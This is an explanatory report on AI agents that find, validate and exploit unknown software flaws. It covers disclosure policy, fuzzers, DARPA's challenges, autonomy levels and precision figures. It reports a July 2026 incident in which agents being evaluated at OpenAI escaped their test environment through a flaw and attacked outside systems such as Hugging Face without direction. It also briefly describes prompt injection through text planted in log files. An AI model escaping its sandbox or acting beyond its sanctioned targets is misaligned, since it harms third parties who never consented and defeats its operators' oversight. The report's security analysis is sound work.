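# Security risks of AI systems that act with little human oversight, including those that discover unknown software vulnerabilities

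## What are a zero-day vulnerability, an AI agent and human oversight?

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions over many steps with tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Companies now give agents long technical tasks with little human checking. In security research, for example, an agent reads a program, looks for a flaw that an intruder could use and tries to prove that the flaw is real. Google's agent Big Sleep reported previously unknown flaws in real-world code as early as 2024. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious unknown flaws, almost always without human intervention. Three months later, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts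 AI models for other developers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) recounts all of these cases in its review of the published evidence. Its researchers are from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another person's passwords. It usually enters as an ordinary programming mistake and ships with the product. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, sat in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before its discovery. By the time a fix circulated in spring 2014, it had left an estimated half a million secure internet servers open to theft, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*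 (2016). (DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense.)

To validate a suspected vulnerability, the finder builds a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. The proof may be a full exploit, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to achieve an effect, such as running an intruder's commands. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires every report to include a reproducer, a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it happened, and does not count a problem that nobody can reproduce as a security bug.

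The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. Maintainers are often unpaid volunteers. The maintainer checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a patch (a change meant to remove the flaw). In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Once the flaw is public, it normally has a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities.

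A patch protects only the machines that install it. Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes the "patch gap" between a fix's release and its installation, and an earlier delay that users rarely see. The maker of a chip driver may have a fix ready, but the phone manufacturers that use the driver have not yet added it to their own updates. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines.

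In the strict sense, a flaw is a zero-day vulnerability from the moment it enters the software until the maintainer learns of it. No fix exists during that time because the maintainer doesn't know one is needed. After disclosure or a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day vulnerability, which is still present on every system that has not been updated. Many people, however, still call it a zero-day during the weeks between the private report and the patch. Users can close an n-day by installing an update, but against a zero-day they can only limit what an intruder could reach, possibly for a long time. An older study found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

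### Coordinated disclosure and its 90 days

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a flaw at once, which alerts attackers to it, and keeping it private indefinitely, which lets the maintainer postpone the repair. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details.

Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) recalls that it set the deadline after its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. With a 90-day limit, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, missing the deadline for only 95. From 2021, the team waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the update.

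Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, that is roughly 1.4% over 90 days, a small risk to accept for an orderly repair. Project Zero was more concerned about rediscovery, and argued for a deadline partly on the grounds that attackers find or buy many of the flaws that defenders report, often enough to affect policy.

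AI systems weaken the assumption further, since many people can now use similar models to search the same code. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, though part of that rise may simply reflect more reports overall. Linux's documentation asks reporters to treat AI-assisted findings as public because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. This evidence doesn't give a new annual rate to compare with the old 5.7%, but it all suggests that different people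 now find the same flaw more often.

Two prominent finders of vulnerabilities have changed their disclosure rules accordingly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will cut that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with those it reports in January 2027 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

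### Fuzzers and the Cyber Grand Challenge

Automated tools searched for software flaws long before language models could read code. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input and checks whether it crashes. To test an image viewer, it might take a valid picture file, change a few bytes, open the result and repeat this millions of times. Most programs immediately reject purely random input, so a good fuzzer produces files that are almost valid. American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that appeared in 2013, also keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and makes further variants from them. Static analysers search the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Both kinds of tool produce many candidate flaws, a large share of them false alarms, and human experts still had to sort them, prove the real ones and write the fixes.

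DARPA tried to automate the whole sequence in its Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's programme page, *CGC*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each team's machine had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies and probe its rivals' copies, all without human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its Pittsburgh team $2 million. The organisers had written the software for the event, hidden the bugs in it and cut the network off from the internet, so the result was weak evidence of how such machines would perform on browsers or operating systems in daily use. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed a proof of principle and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he noted had not gone very far.

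### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, including program code. On its own, it returns one answer to each prompt. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes an agent as a model working in a loop: it observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reasons about the result before choosing the next action. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and a place to run. It can also store notes, so at step 200 the agent still has a record of which ideas failed at step 20.

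Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to check that same image viewer. The agent reads the code that handles picture sizes, identifies a possible mistake, writes a test file and runs the program, but nothing happens. It reads the error log, revises its guess and tries again. Unlike a fuzzer, which would keep altering bytes, the agent chooses its next test based on the code and the last result.

Developers decide how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and separates it from the agent's capability and range of tools. For example, an agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less power to act than one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. Both affect security, because an agent's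 tools limit the damage it can do, and its autonomy affects how much it can do before a person notices.

### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is a person's ability to see, approve, stop or undo what an automated system does. A person can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call having a human "in the loop", or watch the agent as it works and interrupt it if needed, which they call having a human "on the loop". A person can also review logs and results afterwards.

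Each form of oversight has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) rates approval as the strongest control but also the slowest, and approving every step is hardly feasible for an agent that takes thousands of small ones. Watching the agent doesn't slow it down, but it depends on human attention, which fades. Review after the fact can handle large volumes but catches individual harm late, perhaps after an agent has deleted something that nobody can restore. The work therefore recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for the most consequential decisions.

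Some researchers would not count approval as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review AI answers, adopts a distinction by Baum and Laux between approvers and overseers. An approver is part of the process, which produces nothing without that person's contribution, while an overseer stands outside it and corrects what it produces. Someone who adds the required second signature to a cheque is an approver, and an auditor is an overseer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, someone may agree that an agent should "clear out the old files" and never see which folder it picks.

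### The autonomy scale from A0 to A5

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and car makers and regulators use the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by what they have been shown to do on real software, with separate grades for finding a flaw, validating it, patching it and checking the patch.

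| Level | What the system can do | Mowing a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | A person mows with a hand mower |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action | An app suggests when to mow and how short; the person does the mowing |
| A2 | Perform the specific steps that a person sets | A mower cuts the strip that its owner has marked, then stops |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, but not set up each target or recover when stuck | A robot mower covers the garden, but someone must lay out the boundary and pull it from the flower bed |
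| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention | The owner names a garden, and the robot finishes it alone |
| A5 | Choose its own work across many targets over long periods, and recover from its own failures | The robot looks for overgrown gardens and mows one after another all summer |

Unlike a system at A4, a system at A5 picks its own target. A robot mower at A5 may therefore cut a lawn that the owner wanted to grow into a meadow.

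Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower a system's rating, so A4 is compatible with careful review. A system earns a level only if most of the results it delivers are correct, and the share that are correct is its precision. The authors chose precision because people can check every flaw a system reports, but nobody knows how many it missed in real software. A high rating therefore does not guarantee a thorough search. It also does not determine how people must use the system. A company can run an agent with A4 ability, the level that the authors report for finding, validating and patching flaws by November 2026, and still require approval for every command. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

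### Four routes to harm

Attackers can use these systems themselves. Restricting access to a company's model is not enough to prevent this, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have followed the restricted ones within months. Lbath and colleagues found confirmed incidents in which attackers used AI agents, but no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents.

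Even well-meaning finders can discover flaws faster than maintainers fix them. New CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Few records name the tool behind a finding, so AI's contribution is unknown. Maintainers have fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that outside programmes reported to them in bulk. This low rate predates language models, but it now applies to many more flaws, and somebody else may find any that remain unfixed.

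An agent can also take unsanctioned actions, which are actions outside the task or the targets that its operators allowed. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents found and exploited unknown flaws in third-party systems over days to weeks, although no person had directed them to those systems. The operators wanted an evaluation, and the owners of the attacked systems had not consented.

Finally, an outsider can take over someone else's agent. Agents read web pages, emails and log files as they work, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material that the agent then follows, which is called prompt injection. In one experiment, text planted in log files misled a model that was helping to detect intrusions. Security practitioners advise least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. This limits what a hijacked agent can do, but an agent that maintains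 a company's servers still needs a good deal of access.

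## How does an AI system find a flaw that nobody knew about?

An AI agent searches for unknown flaws much as a human researcher does. It reads the code, guesses where it could fail and runs the program to find out. Anthropic explained each step of its own procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. The researchers kept the simple scaffold from their earlier searches for vulnerabilities. Its main instruction is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability in the program.

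### From an isolated container to a human reviewer

The researchers begin with a container, a closed-off environment that holds the program under test and its source code. It has no connection to the internet or to other systems, so the agent can crash the program as often as necessary without disturbing anyone. This protection works only if the container has no exploitable flaw. The OpenAI agents left their test environment through such a flaw in July 2026.

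Next, the model rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. In the image viewer from the earlier example, a file that only lists colour names would get a 1, because it contains nothing an intruder could misuse. A file that opens pictures from the internet would get a 5, since a stranger decides what goes into those pictures. The search starts with the highest-rated files and works down the list.

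Each agent then concentrates on a different file, and the researchers can run many agents at once. Without this division, copies of the same model might find the same flaw hundreds of times.

The agent repeatedly guesses and tests within its file, as in the image viewer example. If a test shows nothing, the agent may add lines to the code that print intermediate values, or use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows what is in its memory. At the end, it either states that it found no flaw or writes a report with a demonstration of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.

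A second agent receives the finished report and checks whether the flaw is real and interesting. It filters out mistaken findings and correct but trivial ones, such as an error that affects one user in a million in an unusual situation. This agent runs on the same model as the first, so it may repeat the first agent's misunderstandings.

Human review is the last step. Anthropic sorts all the findings and sends the most severe to professional security contractors, who check them before the maintainer receives anything. This keeps maintainers from receiving large numbers of doubtful reports, but it is slow. When Anthropic published its account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the company could describe very few of them. For some of the others, it published hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished reports. Once a report is published,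 anyone can recompute its hash and check that Anthropic already had the same text in April. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is serious, and for most of the findings readers still had to rely on Anthropic's own claims.

Many companies keep their source code private. For their programs, Mythos Preview first reconstructs plausible source code from the released software. The agents then search the reconstruction in the same way and check suspected flaws against the original program.

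### Why a computer can confirm memory errors but not logic errors

The main weakness of any such search is false alarms, because a language model can write a detailed and convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. For one large class of flaws, a checking tool can determine whether the reported flaw is real without human review.

Operating systems and web browsers are written largely in C and C++, two programming languages that let a program read or write outside the memory meant for a task. For example, a program may set aside room for five numbers and then mistakenly read the tenth. Programmers call this a memory error. The program often keeps running, using or overwriting data that belongs to something else. AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test version of the program, checks each memory access and stops the program with an error report when one is out of bounds.

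An agent that suspects a memory error only has to produce an input that triggers it. If the memory-checking tool AddressSanitizer stops the program, the error is real, even if the agent explains it poorly. Carlini and colleagues consider this test practically perfect at separating real errors from imagined ones. They reported 112 flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and all proved to be real. However, the tool does not show whether an attacker could reach the error or gain anything from it, and it cannot reveal flaws that no input has triggered.

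A logic error is a gap between what a program does and what it should do. Suppose a login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The program doesn't crash or stray outside its own memory, and it opens the account just as it would for the owner. A checking tool has nothing to detect because the program broke only a rule about who may log in, and that rule may not be written in a form the tool can read.

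A language model can often infer the rule a program is meant to enforce from the names and comments in its code. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview reliably recognises that a login function should admit only authorised users, and it found several ways around such functions in web applications. But the inference may be wrong. A demonstration proves that the program lets a visitor in, but somebody must still decide whether it should. The researchers acknowledge that their near-perfect check is unavailable for this class of flaw. None of the logic flaws they had disclosed in web applications had been patched, so they gave no details that outsiders could examine.

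How easily a flaw can be confirmed also affects whether the public hears about it. Anthropic's team focused on memory errors partly because they were easy to verify and partly because the team had the most experience with them. Its published examples therefore give less evidence of how well the method works on logic errors.

### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a free software library that reads and writes video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg comes from using a single number for two purposes.

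Imagine a cloakroom that numbers its coats from 0 to 999 and hangs a tag numbered 999 on every empty hook. The system works for years because the cloakroom never holds more than a few dozen coats. One evening a thousandth coat arrives and gets the number 999, so the attendant can no longer tell its hook from an empty one.

FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format, contained the same mistake. H.264 divides each picture into slices made up of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges of a block, FFmpeg sometimes uses pixels from the block next to it, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg fills the table in advance with 65,535 to mean "empty", but the counter that numbers the slices can go above 65,535.

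FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mark an entry as empty. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per picture, so none of their slices gets that number. In a picture with 65,536 slices, however, the last one is numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, it compares the slice's number with the "empty" entry beside it and finds a match. It then treats the missing neighbour as a real block, writes outside its memory and crashes.

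A programmer introduced the double use of the number in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they expect it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The maintainers have since fixed it.

Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The line fails only for a particular number, and a fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce a picture with 65,536 slices. The fuzzer also probably gets no signal that it is getting closer, because the 60,000th slice passes through much the same code as the sixth. An agent that reads the code can notice that the counter may exceed the table's range and that one value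 in the table has a special meaning. It can then build the unusual picture needed to test the idea.

Anthropic sees this example as evidence of a qualitative difference between language models and older tools. But the comparison favours the language model, because fuzzers had searched FFmpeg for years and maintainers had fixed what they found, so the flaws that remained in 2026 were mostly ones that fuzzers miss. The example shows that the model can find flaws of this kind, but not which method would find more flaws in untested code.

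### What a search costs

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered standard internet connections. It came from two mistakes in the code that tracks received data. One was harmless by itself, and the other seemed impossible to trigger because a single number had to be below one limit and above a higher one at the same time. But when the number was extremely far from the limits, the computer's arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true. OpenBSD's developers have patched the flaw.

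Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD 1,000 times for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. The runs produced the 27-year-old flaw, which was the most critical of the search, and several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost at most $500, excluding the time people spend checking the results. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs.

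The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but as the researchers point out, that run could be singled out only in hindsight. Anyone looking for a flaw that severe would have had to pay for all 1,000 runs, about $20,000 in total. Finding another could cost more, since a further 1,000 runs might turn up nothing as serious.

### Big Sleep starts from an old mistake

Big Sleep is an agent developed jointly by Google's Project Zero and the company's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent a recent change to a program and asked it to find related problems that the change had not fixed. Attackers had long exploited close variants of flaws that maintainers had already patched. The team thought this targeted search suited the models of the time better than an open-ended one, because the agent started from a concrete theory that a similar mistake might exist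 nearby.

The test used SQLite, a widely used database engine. People did more of the preparation than in Anthropic's procedure, collecting recent changes to its code and removing the trivial ones by hand. The agent then received the text of a change, the developer's note about it, and tools to browse the code and run the program in a debugger.

In the successful run, the agent first suspected a problem in how SQLite handles certain search conditions. Its first test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed. The agent read the error message, looked for a component that was present and rewrote the test. The program then crashed because of a slightly different mistake from the one the agent had suspected, and the agent explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

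The mistake in SQLite resembles the one in FFmpeg. One field in SQLite normally holds a column's number, but a value of −1 refers to a row's identifier. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number. In the test version, a safety check written by SQLite's developers caught the error. The normal version leaves such checks out, so the program would have written to the wrong place in memory. The developers fixed the flaw in October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw reached an official release.

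Fuzzers had missed this flaw partly because one regular fuzzing setup for SQLite did not include the affected component, and another used an older version without the mistake. The team then fuzzed the right version for 150 hours of processor time and still did not find it. However, the fuzzer it used, American Fuzzy Lop, works poorly on text-based formats such as database queries, and the team judged that a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably find at least as many flaws as the agent. Big Sleep has since found another memory error in SQLite, which affected all versions before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

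### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge combines fuzzers with models

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to its Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, modelling most of them on past flaws. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help and could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), each system could use the internet only to reach approved models and the material it needed to build its software.

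Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, examined the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records. Several of them come from the winning team, Team Atlanta, or from the organisers, which gave them unusually good access but also a stake in how the contest is seen.

Most of the systems used both fuzzers and agents to attack a program. The fuzzers ran in parallel. Language models supplied their first inputs, usually by writing small programs that generated promising ones. The agents read the code, listed suspicious places and tried to trigger a crash in each. When an agent's input almost caused a crash, a fuzzer could vary it thousands of times until it did. Some systems also passed information from the fuzzers to the agents, so that an agent could concentrate on code that the fuzzers had reached without causing a crash.

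Some teams relied on models much more than others. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used them mainly to help its fuzzers. Theori, which came third, built its system around them, and its leader said the system would still work without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

To estimate what the models added, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzers on the same targets. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 seeded flaws, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C but only 4 of the 23 in programs written in Java. The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Many of these needed a valid file in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or an input that still made sense after the program decompressed or decoded it. A fuzzer's random changes usually break such an input, while a model can work out the format from the code. In 15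 of the 22 cases, however, the system was given the recent change to examine, which greatly narrowed the search. The fuzzers also ran for no more than six hours at a time, so longer runs might have found some of the 22 flaws.

The systems found far more seeded flaws in the final than in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA (2024) published the semifinal counts, and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final's results. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues later counted more of these than DARPA had at first.

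| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded, semifinal 2024 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Seeded, final 2025 | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, final 2025, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real, final 2025, later count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

DARPA first announced 70 seeded flaws but later corrected the number to 63, so the rates of 77% and 61% in early press reports are out of date. The real flaws matter more for judging the method, because the organisers designed the seeded ones to be found. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat results on seeded flaws as benchmark evidence. People still had to check the real flaws, so OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, brought in a partner organisation, which chose the security firm Ada Logics to verify them and report them to maintainers.

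DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as the cost of one success. A success could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's report or a bundle that links such results, so $152 is not the price of a newly found flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of different flaws, so the count presumably includes many repeated results. Divided by the 54 seeded and 25 real flaws, the total comes to about $4,500 per flaw. That figure also covers patches and the work of seven competitors who often found the same things, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure for OpenBSD.

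Much of the difference between the teams came from reliability. Preparing the network tool Wireshark for testing filled about a terabyte of disk space, which probably helped to knock two leading systems out of the contest early. Automatic confirmation also failed in unexpected ways. One seeded flaw appeared only on a program's second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs. Another required a checking tool other than AddressSanitizer, and only one of the seven systems handled it correctly, although several had included the right tool.

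At least one of the systems has kept finding flaws outside the contest. FuzzingBrain, the team that finished fourth, reports finding 62 new flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these flaws and patched 36.

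## How well do these systems work, and how much do people still do?

Accounts of what AI systems achieve in vulnerability research come from academic papers, company blogs, maintainers and news reports, and few measure the same thing. Lbath and colleagues placed these accounts on their scale from A0 to A5 to map what systems had done by 7 November 2026. For each of the four tasks, from finding a flaw to checking its patch, the map also shows who could use the system at the time: only its developer, selected partners, anyone who signed up, or anyone who downloaded the model.

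### Building the capability map

The researchers collected 53,057 sources and left most of the reading to AI agents. About 6,600 of the sources reported a relevant result on real software from 2024 or later. A language model ranked these, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude models read the top 1,100 in full. The agents had to support every value they recorded with a sentence copied from the source. A script found 99.6% of those sentences word for word in the sources, so the agents invented very few quotations, though they could still have misread real ones.

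Other agents combined the readings into steps, each giving the date when a system first reached a certain level. To check the result, two authors scored the 16 most recent entries themselves and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. They then wrote down the rules behind their own judgements, had the agents rescore the whole map, and compared every step with its sources. They agreed with the agents on 107 of the 119 steps they kept. Agreement may have risen partly because they were reviewing existing scores instead of scoring from scratch. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the steps that both rated, so the exact level is partly a matter of judgement.

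The final map has 128 steps. Its main conclusions rest on the 85 steps with direct evidence from real software. Another 35 are based on benchmarks and 8 on inference. Evidence is graded by how far an outsider can check it. A developer's unsupported claim gets the lowest grade, named targets or public advisories get a higher one, and independent confirmation gets the highest. A small sample alone cannot establish a level. Anthropic's models helped score evidence about Anthropic's own products, which is a weakness, and the preprint still awaits peer review.

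### From single steps to unattended work

In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps in procedures that people had designed. By October 2025, agents could do each of the four tasks on a given target without human intervention.

| Date | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A2 | Models write test programs for fuzzers and draft fixes for alerts |
| Late 2024 | A3 for finding flaws | Agents such as Big Sleep find zero-days in real software |
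| June 2025 | A4 for finding and validating | 72% of 886 reports by the agent XBOW count as genuine |
| August 2025 | A4 with expert precision for finding and validating | 97% of the zero-days that an agent reports in Android apps hold up |
| October 2025 | A4 for patching and checking patches | Google's CodeMender has contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects |
| May 2026 | A4 with expert precision in code that experts had examined for years | 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview prove valid |
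| September 2026 | A4 with expert precision for patching and checking patches | OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners, has to undo 0.53% of its fixes |

"Expert" here means as precise as a human expert, or correct about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for human experts. The June 2025 date is the least certain of the early ones because it comes from the developer's own report. If that report is excluded, the earliest date for unattended discovery is August 2025.

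There is less evidence on patching than on discovery, because few developers count how many of their patches hold up. Even OpenAI's low figure may not reflect incomplete fixes, since engineers usually undo a fix because it broke something, and a fix that leaves part of the flaw in place may break nothing. Most of the evidence that agents can check their own patches comes from the agents' developers. If we count only results that outsiders can check, no system does this unattended before September 2026.

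The map records A5, where a system chooses its own targets, only for agents being evaluated in AI laboratories. This entry is based on the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

### How many reported flaws are real

XBOW is a commercial agent that tests websites and online services. It competed on HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. According to XBOW's published counts, companies had resolved 130 of its reports and acknowledged another 303, most of which they had not fixed. They marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable.

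These add up to the 886 closed reports, and the 72% rate is right only if duplicates count as genuine. A duplicate describes a real flaw that somebody else had already reported. Excluding duplicates gives 64%, and counting them as failures gives 49%, which would fall just short of the map's requirement that most results hold up.

XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required, so the figure reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. The agent confirms its findings with deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules and give the same answer every time, rather than with a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributes its success to these checks, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

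The figure for Mythos Preview comes from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 such findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious flaws. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

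The model's severity ratings had looked more reliable in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed with them exactly in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers have given lower ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed findings. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

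Garrity also doubts Anthropic's precision figures, because the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. But maintainers had not yet resolved another 2,096, and withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than fixing a real flaw. The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, roughly what a precision of 90% would produce, though the share may still grow. Results also vary between projects. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

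The highest of the three rates comes from an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports it produced with a published harness proved true, but those reports covered a single production codebase. The rate doesn't show that it finds bugs better than Mythos Preview, because the two searched different code and a system can raise its precision by reporting only the flaws it rates most likely to be real.

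None of these rates accounts for the flaws a system missed. An agent that reports ten real flaws and no false ones has perfect precision, even if the program contains a thousand flaws.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Carlini and colleagues compared models' ability to write exploits using flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier public model, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs from web pages. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed the flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control over the processor in 29 further attempts. The results show a large gap between the models, but the researchers did not give the exact number of attempts needed to calculate success rates.

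The test copy of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had acknowledged that Firefox's full defences would have stopped the earlier Opus 4.6 exploits. An attacker would need a further flaw to get past the sandbox. Mythos Preview did combine flaws in this way against browsers, but Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws remained unpatched.

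A broader test used about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters these programs. The researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
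|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many minor crashes as either older model, depending on whether the older models' two counts overlap. It also reached the highest severity level ten times, all on fully patched programs, while the older models never reached it. Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a low rate (about 0.14%), but an attacker can repeat attempts cheaply and needs only one success on the right program.

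In its most complete public example, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the operating system FreeBSD, then wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of the machine. This took several hours, and nobody intervened after the initial request. When an outside company used Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, the model needed human guidance. However, FreeBSD was an unusually favourable target because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that code.

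Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but Mythos Preview could not exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. The model succeeded at local attacks, in which the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control, since a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a protected part of memory.

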